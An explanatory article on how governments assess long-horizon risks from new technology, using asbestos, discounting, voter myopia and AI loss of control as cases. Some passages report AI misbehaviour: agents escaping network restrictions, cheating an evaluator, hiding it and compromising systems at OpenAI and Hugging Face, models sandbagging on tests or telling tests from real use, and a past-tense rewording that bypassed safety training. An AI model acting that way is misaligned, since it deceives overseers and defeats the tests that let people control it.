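# How governments assess long-horizon risks from emerging technologies

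## What does it mean for a government to assess a long-term technology risk?

A long-horizon risk is a possible harm that would arrive, or reach full size, years or decades after the decisions that cause or prevent it. New technologies create many such risks because a product can spread through an economy long before anyone can measure the harm it does. To assess a long-horizon risk, government officials or advisers try to work out what the harm might be, how likely it is, and how much weight it deserves in ministers' and legislators' current decisions.

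Asbestos shows how such a harm differs from a present hazard. Breathing in its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills soon after symptoms appear. Those symptoms typically take at least 30 years to develop, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Most of today's deaths therefore result from heavy industrial use between 1950 and 1980. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, according to *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), from the asbestos training body UKATA. By contrast, incidents at work killed 126 workers in the year to March 2026, according to *HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics* (2026), from the law firm Forbes Solicitors. After an accident, an inspector can look for the cause on site and see fairly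 soon whether a new rule has helped. An official in 1965 who wanted to count the mesothelioma deaths from that year's asbestos would have had to wait until about 1995, when it would have been too late to undo the exposure.

Artificial intelligence (AI) presents both kinds of harm at once. Criminals already use AI-generated content for scams and fraud, while loss of control is a possible harm from future systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that governments requested after a 2023 summit, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think the result could be as bad as human extinction, while others find the idea implausible. The report argues that decisions made today will shape whether future systems pose this risk.

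In February 2026, existing AI systems were judged not yet able to cause a severe loss of human control. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguished this incident from severe loss of control, and gave no probability or date for the latter. Investigators can study the incident, but the larger harm it may foreshadow is still a long-horizon risk, and nobody can say with confidence how many years separate the two.

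### Four steps, and how each can fail

Published frameworks divide the work in different ways. *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses seven steps. The *Risk Governance Framework*, from the IRGC, a body that advises on risk policy, begins with framing and early warning, then covers assessment, evaluation and management. The frameworks share four tasks: noticing a possible harm, estimating its likelihood and size, deciding how much it matters, and passing the result to a person who can act.

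The simplest reason a government misses a new risk is that nobody is responsible for spotting it. Ireland has no dedicated institution for this, though two departments run separate national risk assessments. The OECD, in *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, thinks this arrangement may lead to overlaps or gaps. South Korea set up a centre to spot new risks after the fatal crowd crush in Itaewon, Seoul, in 2022. A dedicated office can still miss risks if the evidence is scattered or hidden. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. AI models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may not reveal a dangerous capability.

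Chemical regulators have a settled routine for estimating how likely and how large a harm is. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) sets it out in detail. Assessors establish what kind of injury a substance can cause, how the injury varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in. They then combine these findings to estimate how likely the harm is.

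Assessors must use judgement to estimate risk at low doses. Laboratories generally give animals far higher doses than people ever meet, so assessors must extend a curve below the range in which anyone has observed an effect. One plausible curve drops to zero at some threshold, while another leaves a small risk at every dose. The data may not settle which is right, and the choice determines whether the answer is "no risk" or "some cancers". The guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore prescribed a default model for cancer, and anyone who preferred a threshold had to produce adequate evidence for it. The Council calls this a science-policy choice. An estimate can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because a reasonable assumption, adopted early and then forgotten, may determine the result.

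Loss of control has no past trend to extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues had evidence from laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory, but found it insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities would develop into that risk. Definitions of the risk also differ. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, restrain or stop an autonomous system. This is broader than the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which covers nearly irreversible cases. The probability of loss of control under the broader definition must be at least as high as under the narrower one, so two officials who quote different probabilities may not disagree if they are using different definitions.

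How much a harm matters is partly a question of values. An official who accepts an estimate of a risk must still weigh it against the technology's benefits and other uses of public money. The ranking method can also affect the result. An OECD expert group on AI listed 36 potential risks and rated each for importance and "actionability", meaning roughly whether anyone could do something about it. The ratings guided the choice of ten priorities. This is a sensible way to draw up a work plan, but a grave risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce may score low on actionability, so the final list is not a ranking of the risks by severity.

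The last task, passing the result on, is a weak point even in well-funded systems. The OECD found no direct process in the US Department of Homeland Security that connects the assessment of emerging risks to budgets, strategy and policy. Recommendations move forward when they happen to catch the leadership's attention, so a good analysis can get no further than the person who commissioned it.

### Expected harm and tail risk

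The usual way to combine likelihood and size is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × loss

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing over the next ten years, and a failure would kill 200 people. The expected harm is 0.01 × 200, or 2 deaths. This figure is an average over many such dams, any one of which would kill either 200 people or none. It is useful for comparing risks. For example, a road junction where three people are almost certain to die over the same ten years would get less news coverage than a dam failure, but its expected harm is higher than the dam's.

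When a technology could turn out in several ways, the assessor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Serious accident | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,010 expected deaths, and the catastrophe accounts for 99% of them. It is a tail risk, an unlikely outcome (at the thin end, or "tail", of a probability curve) whose harm is so large that it can dominate the total expected harm. An assessor who drops the bottom row because the catastrophe will probably never happen would count only about 10 expected deaths.

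The total depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. It falls to about 110 if that probability is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and rises to about 10,010 if it is 1%. A new technology has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability. The same arithmetic could also justify heavy spending against almost any imaginable disaster, provided that someone assigns it a large enough loss. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a reason to examine its probability closely, but it does not settle how much to spend.

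Bengio and colleagues describe disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Some experts think it is likely enough to merit attention because the stakes are so high, while others think the probability is close to zero. They disagree because they have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

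### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The table works only because every row has a probability. In the strict sense, "risk" means that assessors know the possible outcomes and can put a reliable probability on each, as a motor insurer can with a million drivers. (In everyday and official use, "risk" also means any possible harm, as it does in "long-horizon risk".) Under uncertainty, assessors can list the outcomes but cannot give precise probabilities for them. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, traces this idea to a 1921 work by the economist Frank Knight. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

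Definitions of deep uncertainty differ. The IPCC uses "Knightian" and "deep" uncertainty as synonyms. The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines deep uncertainty more broadly, to include disagreement over how the system works and how to value the possible results. For example, two groups of experts could share every forecast about AI and employment and still disagree about what to do, because one cares most about total income and the other about who loses a job.

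What a government can honestly report depends on whether it faces risk, uncertainty or deep uncertainty. Under risk, a single figure for expected harm may be enough. Under uncertainty, the IPCC advises reporting a range of plausible values so that decision-makers can apply their own views on precaution. Under deep uncertainty, even a range may be falsely reassuring, because the worst outcome may be one that nobody has identified. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) therefore describes five possible futures without assigning a likelihood to any of them. The Office still warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm if governments do not intervene.

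The Government Office for Science also holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data. This seems too strong as a general rule. The danger of asbestos was once uncertain, and can now be estimated from decades of death certificates. But those data arrived after the exposures that mattered most. This illustrates the evidence dilemma, in which a government can either act on weak evidence or wait until action may come too late.

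### Who does the work

No single type of body carries out all four steps. The main ones are these:

- Ministries assess risks in their own field or for the government as a whole. In Ireland, the prime minister's department publishes a yearly review of strategic risks.
- Parliamentary offices, such as the former Office of Technology Assessment in the US Congress, study technologies on behalf of legislators.
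- Regulators, such as the EPA, estimate the harm from particular products or pollutants and can set limits on them.
- Security planners, such as Israel's National Emergency Management Authority, merge threat assessments from many agencies into one national document and prepare for emergencies.
- Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine new AI models for dangerous capabilities before and after release.
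- International panels, such as the IPCC and the UN panel on AI, review the evidence for many governments at once.

### Why an accurate assessment can change nothing

Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything. The National Research Council distinguishes risk assessment, which describes the probability and degree of harm, from risk management, in which officials consider that assessment alongside costs, technical feasibility and offsetting benefits and decide what to do. Regulation is part of risk management. The UN panel on AI does only risk assessment, and *AI explained* (UN News, July 2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

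Assessment and regulation can each happen without the other. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, so officials did not need to estimate how many people a given dose would harm. Britain has come closer to assessing advanced AI without regulating it. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), recorded that the government had not introduced that legislation by October 2026. The government had taken powers to make some AI safety regulations, mainly to address illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. The AI Security Institute kept testing models throughout.

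A correct finding can still have no effect on what a government does. The law may limit its influence. Some US statutes call for the lowest emissions that are technically feasible, regardless of the estimated remaining risk. The people who produce the finding may also have no authority over those who must respond. Korea's risk centre sends its results to ministries, with reminders every six months, but no agency has to comply. In Ireland, the OECD found that nobody at the centre of government had the "reach" into departments to check whether they had carried out recommendations. A government may also accept an assessment and still decide that the technology's benefits are worth the danger. That decision can be reasonable, and an assessor who treats every such case as a failure is confusing the assessment of a risk with the decision about whether to accept it.

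In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of past hazards, the European Environment Agency observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short-term, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, usually come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. A factory owner in 1900 could put a price on dust control, but no one could yet know which workers would fall ill decades later.

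Asbestos is one of the study's cases. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured people who breathed it, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under the microscope. She was describing damage from dust and could not have predicted the number of later cancers. But her observation was correct, and she made it as a government inspector half a century before the asbestos use that accounts for most of today's mesothelioma deaths. The European Environment Agency notes that the UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, one hundred years after Deane's report.

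## Why is evidence scarce while decisions are still easy to change?

Most evidence about a technology's harms comes from people using it, and the more people use a technology, the harder it becomes to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

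Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now anyone can measure the harms, but change is difficult because roads, refineries and jobs have grown up around the car and would have to change too. Many of the people who depend on them will oppose the change.

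The dilemma does not hold in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares it with about forty years of experience and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel gives off, so regulators can estimate its pollution before millions are sold. The hardest cases have been those where the harm came about in an unexpected way. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in large-scale use in the 1970s when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

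AI does not fit neatly into either group. The article lists it among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. Police know roughly what to look for in AI-assisted fraud because it is still fraud. Loss of control over AI has no such precedent, so Collingridge's argument applies to it much more strongly.

### The pacing problem

Even a government that knows what to do may act too late, because laws usually change more slowly than technology. This lag, called the pacing problem, overlaps with the Collingridge dilemma. Although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, the two call for different remedies. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, but a parliament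 that could pass a law in a week would still not have known in 1908 what to do about cars. Only better evidence, or a technology that is easier to change, helps with the Collingridge dilemma.

The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly 35 to 500 times longer over three years, so a law that took that long to pass would apply to a different kind of system from the one legislators first debated.

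Fast adoption also shortens the period in which decisions are easy to change. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the Panel estimates that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

### The evidence dilemma

Because evidence and laws both develop slowly, governments face the evidence dilemma. Waiting is risky, but Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench a policy that does not work or even does harm. On this account, rules can become entrenched just as technologies can, which was Collingridge's main worry.

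The Panel's July 2026 report describes the same dilemma and calls it "serious but not insurmountable". This is not independent confirmation, because the Panel cites the report by Bengio and colleagues on this point, and Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the Panel. Neither group recommends a choice to governments, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres did at the launch of the Panel's report. His message to them was "do not wait", UN News reported.

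Bengio and colleagues sort the underlying difficulties into four categories:

- Gaps in scientific understanding: researchers cannot reliably predict or explain what an AI system will do.
- Information asymmetries: developers know things about their systems that governments do not.
- Market failures: companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause to others, and a company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.
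- Institutional design and coordination challenges: governments and research bodies adapt slowly, and countries find it hard to act together.

The gaps in scientific understanding would remain even if every company disclosed all its internal information. Developers train a model towards a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word in a text, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. That target captures only part of what they want. The trained model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

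Developers and governments rely heavily on tests, but the results can be misleading. A model may score well because it memorised the answers during training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format. It may also do worse on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments.

Even a well-designed, honestly run test can fail to predict what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models, so an official who saw only the scores would have had no reason to worry. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark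 results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Testers also cannot try everything that users will. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

One response the Panel discusses is to keep measuring a system after release, with real users and tasks. This should produce better evidence, but only after people have begun to rely on the system, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a smaller scale. Evidence from use can also be inconclusive. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If so, other countries cannot assume that either result applies to them.

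### Institutions slower than the technology

The pacing problem is one of the institutional challenges, but faster lawmaking would not fully solve it. According to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. A rule can also go out of date while it is still being negotiated. For example, it might depend on how much computing power a developer uses in training, and developers might then find other ways to improve their models.

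International agreement is even slower. Without it, a company may move to a country with looser rules. But agreement also gives governments less freedom to experiment and find out which rules work, so it can leave them with less evidence.

While evidence accumulates, the technology becomes harder to change. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and repairing the fault may disrupt all of them. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a model has good reason to resist its withdrawal, even if it proves flawed.

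### What is waiting worth?

Whether a government should wait depends largely on how much it could still do later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 10 and would completely prevent a harm if the government adopted it now. There is a 20% chance that the harm is real, in which case it would cause a loss of 100. If the government waits, it will learn whether the harm is real and can buy the safeguard only if it needs it, but a late safeguard prevents only part of the loss.

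average cost of waiting = 20% × (10 + the loss that late action fails to prevent)

| Share of the loss that late action prevents | Loss that remains | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 60 | 14 | 10 |

If late action still prevents 90% of the loss, waiting is clearly better, because four times out of five the government will never need the safeguard. At 60%, the two choices cost the same on average, and below that, acting now is cheaper on average, even though the harm will probably never happen.

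The break-even point rises with the probability of harm. If that probability is 50%, late action must prevent 90% of the loss to be as good as acting now, but if it is 10%, late action has to prevent only 10% of the loss. Two ministers who agree about everything except the probability could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a calculation error.

The economics behind this goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop wilderness when development is irreversible and later evidence might show that the land was worth more untouched. The chance to learn more is an extra reason to preserve the land. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the first row of the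 table, the chance to learn before deciding is worth 6, because a government that had to make a final decision today would do best to pay 10.

This argument can be misapplied to AI policy, where "wait and see" usually means that companies go ahead while the government holds back its rules. For Arrow and Fisher, waiting meant leaving the land alone. If releasing a model cannot be undone, their reasoning supports delaying the release. This applies to some releases, since the Panel notes that a developer cannot restrict or withdraw access to a model once it has put it into the open domain.

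But rules can impose irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use. A company that buys such equipment to comply with a mistaken rule may never recover the money. Officials therefore have to compare the commitments that would be made with and without the rule, and judge which would be harder to undo.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is only partly true of AI. Researchers can learn a good deal in laboratories, but some harms show up only in use, so a government that stopped every release would also lose that evidence. This is an argument for small, closely watched releases, at least where a failure would stay small.

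### The case for precaution, and against it

The precautionary principle holds that a government may act against a serious or irreversible harm before the science is settled. The best argument for it is that a government can repeal an unnecessary rule, at some cost, but cannot undo the exposure of a generation of workers to asbestos. Rules may also be harder to pass later, because by then an industry will have money and jobs at stake.

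Precaution has sometimes worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as examples. Engineers could not calculate every way such complex systems might fail, so they built in several layers of protection.

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is another possible success. In the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism could escape and spread. Scientists paused the research, assessed the danger and resumed with tighter laboratory safety, and no catastrophe followed. This does not prove that the pause was necessary, or even that the assessment was sound, since the scientists may have been lucky. The pause was also relatively easy to organise because the researchers belonged to a small network and public funders had influence over their work. By contrast, the Panel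 reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

The most serious objection to the precautionary principle is that precaution can also cause deaths. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and the article gives a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. It also cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. A government that blocked nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead could easily have caused more deaths than it prevented. The principle gives little help here because both options can cause serious harm.

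Delaying AI can also mean losing its benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The Panel says this screening and an existing network of follow-up care saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. A rule that delayed the screening would have harmed people, but nobody would have identified them as its victims.

The calculation should include such losses. Suppose the safeguard in the example also blocks benefits worth 8, no matter when the government adopts it, so its total cost is 18. If late action prevents only 40% of the loss, waiting costs an average of 20% × (18 + 60), or 15.6. Waiting is now cheaper than acting immediately, which costs 18, although it was more expensive before the blocked benefits were counted.

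Early rules may also address the wrong problems and then stay in place. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants more AI governance, warns that the AI Act may be premature and will be difficult to amend. The Act could commit European institutions to an approach that does not match how AI develops, and it does not cover several risks that concern the Centre, including those in defence and the labour market.

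### Learning from incidents

A government could avoid some of these mistakes by responding to harms that have actually occurred. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) defends a "pragmatic" approach of this kind. Officials would collect and publish cases in which AI had unexpected effects, test policies on a small scale, and revise them based on the results. People harmed by AI would have clear ways to complain and obtain redress, which few have now. The approach is attractive to a government facing the evidence dilemma because it ties each rule to a known problem.

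The obvious objection is that some failures allow no second attempt. US nuclear regulators could tighten their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima because the regulator and the industry still existed. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no such opportunity. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this objection, but answer that their approach leaves room for foresight and precaution, and that most AI failures today are observable and happen repeatedly, so society can improve its safeguards before the stakes become too high. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

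Their answer works if small failures give warning of large ones. The 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face may have been such a warning. But the fact that most failures are small is weak evidence about the rare large one, and a system that behaves well while people are watching may give no warning. In terms of the worked example, learning from incidents is a good policy when late action can prevent most of the harm, and a bad one when it can prevent almost none.

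Collingridge thought governments could avoid later regret without having to predict a technology's effects early. He advised choosing technologies that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. In practice this might mean building many small installations instead of a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low, and using more than one technology for the same job. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect these remedies.

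The worked example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose the safeguard again costs 10, and spending 3 today would make the technology easier to correct, raising the share of the loss that late action prevents from 40% to 90%. The government could then wait at an average cost of 4, or 7 including the initial 3. That is cheaper than adopting the full safeguard now, at 10, or waiting unprepared, at 14.

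Croy objects that nobody can know these prices early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost, or how much it was worth paying to keep cars easy to change. Collingridge replied that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself. For AI this is partly right. An official can see, without predicting any particular harm, that a company can switch off a model running on its own computers but cannot call back copies that other people have downloaded. But Croy is right that officials need some forecast of the harm to decide how much to pay for the ability to switch a model off.

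## Why do governments give distant harm so little weight?

A government might refuse to pay to keep a technology easy to correct even if it knew exactly how much that would cost. Its ministers must win elections long before most of the benefit arrives, and its economists discount benefits for each year of delay. Either problem could lead a government to neglect distant harm even if the other were fixed.

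### What voters reward

Natural disasters make a good test of electoral incentives, because a government can spend money before or after a flood. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares the two kinds of spending using US records. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, it matches each county's vote for the president's party with the disaster damage and federal money of the previous three years. Relief went mostly to people who had lost something, such as farmers with ruined crops. Preparedness money paid for flood defences, fire training, earthquake planning and similar work. The study compares each county with itself in other elections and allows for the national swing, so places that always vote Republican or always flood should not distort the result.

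When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On average, each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain in votes.

Yet spending an extra 1% on preparedness, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or roughly $7 for each $1. Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra put the full value of $1 at about $15. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably return less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. But the return would have to be far lower to justify spending so little on preparedness.

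Healy and Malhotra tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A later president gets the credit | Count only projects that began and ended within one term | Still no votes for preparedness |
| Voters remember only the final year | Count only spending in the year before the election | Much the same results as for three years |
| Voters notice only big projects | Look for a size above which preparedness wins votes | No such size |
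| Voters prefer money paid to them personally | Separate payments to individuals from shared benefits | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |

Voters might also reward preparedness if it came as a personal payment, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending did, which is too little to test this. The researchers also had no measure of news coverage, which may matter a great deal because a rescue is more newsworthy than a drainage ditch.

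The government did not distribute relief at random, so some doubt remains about cause and effect. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but other differences between counties could still affect the result. Hurricane Katrina does not fit the pattern. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after the storm, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

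*Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that events outside a politician's control can change how sensible people vote, because a crisis lets them see how capable the politician is. On this account, voters learn something about a president from the response to a flood, but little from a levee that has never faced high water. The president therefore has the same reason to neglect the levee whether voters are sensible or foolish.

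If prevention wins no votes, urging ministers to think ahead will achieve little. One possible reform is to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9% better in the participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties as the cause.

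A disaster elsewhere can also create support. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, even in counties that would gain little from it directly. The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named it their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller than it looks.

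A law that reserved a fixed share of disaster budgets for prevention would make prevention funding depend less on public attention. A similar law might suit AI safety, where the money also goes to nobody in particular and success also means that no disaster happens. Those two features seem to make preparedness unpopular.

### Impatience or doubt?

Healy and Malhotra could observe how people voted, but not why they cared so little about future protection. Impatience is the obvious explanation. Jacobs and Matthews tested it in *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), using an experiment about a proposed reform of Social Security, the US public pension programme. The reform would impose immediate costs to prevent a later funding crisis. Some participants read that the crisis would otherwise come in 40 years, and others that it would come in five.

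In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers reported that support was nearly 20% higher when the benefits were five years away. They found little evidence that this was due to impatience or to consumption smoothing, the idea that people avoid sacrifices today because they expect to be better off later. The main cause was doubt that the policy would work as promised over the longer period and that later politicians would stick to it.

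People who doubt that a policy will last can seem impatient. Suppose that a perfectly patient citizen thinks the government has a one in five chance of scrapping a policy in each four-year term. That gives the policy an 11% chance of surviving ten terms, so the citizen will value a benefit 40 years away at about 11% of its promised size. An impatient person who was certain of getting the benefit would value it the same if they discounted it by 5.7% a year. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey methods tend to mix up attitudes to time with attitudes to risk, so some of the impatience in earlier surveys may have been distrust.

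A campaign to make people care more about their grandchildren would do little to persuade citizens who already care but don't expect the money to be spent as promised. They need reasons to believe the promise, such as a protected fund, published milestones, an independent auditor or agreement between the main parties. Their doubts may be justified, as the British government's delay over its promised AI rules shows.

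Making promises hard to break has a drawback, because a law that binds future ministers will hold them just as firmly to a bad policy. A reasonable compromise is to set the funding and the duty to report in law but let officials change the methods. This might reassure people who distrust politicians, but it would do less for those who doubt that anyone knows what works. The government would need better evidence to reassure them.

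Neither study involved AI, and both took place in one country. Pension reform also differs from flood defence, because almost everyone expects to grow old but few people expect to be flooded. The findings still fit together reasonably well. Voters who doubt that a levee will ever be needed, or that it will hold, have no reason to thank the president who built it, but they can be sure of a relief cheque they have received.

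### Psychological bias and rare catastrophes

Some writers on catastrophic risk blame human psychology more than elections. According to this view, which Nathan and Hyams (2021) set out in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, people tend to judge how likely an event is by how often it has happened, so they give too little weight to disasters that have never occurred. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one could survive to observe it. If this view is right, even a minister who never faced voters would underrate such dangers. Its supporters therefore favour institutions that push officials to think further ahead, including bodies that represent future generations.

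The psychological evidence for neglect is mixed. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often give small probabilities too much weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that the weight depends on how people learn the odds. People who read a description of a gamble gave the rare outcome too much weight, while those who learned by trying the gamble repeatedly gave it too little. Many in the second group had seldom or never seen the rare outcome.

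This helps explain why governments may ignore a danger for decades and then overreact. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the US government may have paid too much attention to airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a bias that can produce both neglect and panic doesn't explain neglect well on its own. Counting past cases is also a sensible way to estimate most risks, such as road accidents, but it is unreliable for risks with no relevant precedent.

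Nathan and Hyams's interviews give another reason for caution. In late 2019 and 2020 they spoke to 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies and outside organisations. Many were aware of the danger and thought existing arrangements for catastrophic risks were inadequate, and several said it would take a disaster to improve them. In early 2020 a UN official working on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

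The interviews suggest that removing this bias would not be enough, since officials who see a danger clearly may still lack the power or incentive to act. They do not show that bias is unimportant, because the sample was small, the researchers found some participants through their own contacts, and people who work on new technologies may be less prone to the bias than the ministers they advise.

### The arithmetic of discounting

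Discounting can lead official appraisals to give distant harm little weight, even when nobody involved is biased or seeking votes. To compare costs and benefits in different years, officials reduce the value of future ones by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. They adjust for inflation separately.

present value = future loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Economists often work out the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician:

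discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × growth)

- Pure time preference is the amount by which a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later. If it is zero, the wellbeing of a person in 2100 counts as much as that of a person today.
- Growth is the expected yearly rise in what the average person consumes.
- The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to that person.

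HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from Britain's finance ministry, used 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for the elasticity and 2% for growth, which together give 2.5%. The Treasury added 1% for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, for a total of 3.5%. More than half of that total came from the assumption that people in the future will be richer.

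Small differences in the rate become very large over time. The table shows how much a loss of $1 trillion counts for today.

| Years until the loss | At 2% | At 3% | At 3.5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 billion | $744 billion | $709 billion | $508 billion |
| 30 | $552 billion | $412 billion | $356 billion | $131 billion |
| 100 | $138 billion | $52 billion | $32 billion | $1.2 billion |

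A government that used 7% would refuse to spend $2 billion today to prevent, with certainty, a $1 trillion loss a century from now.

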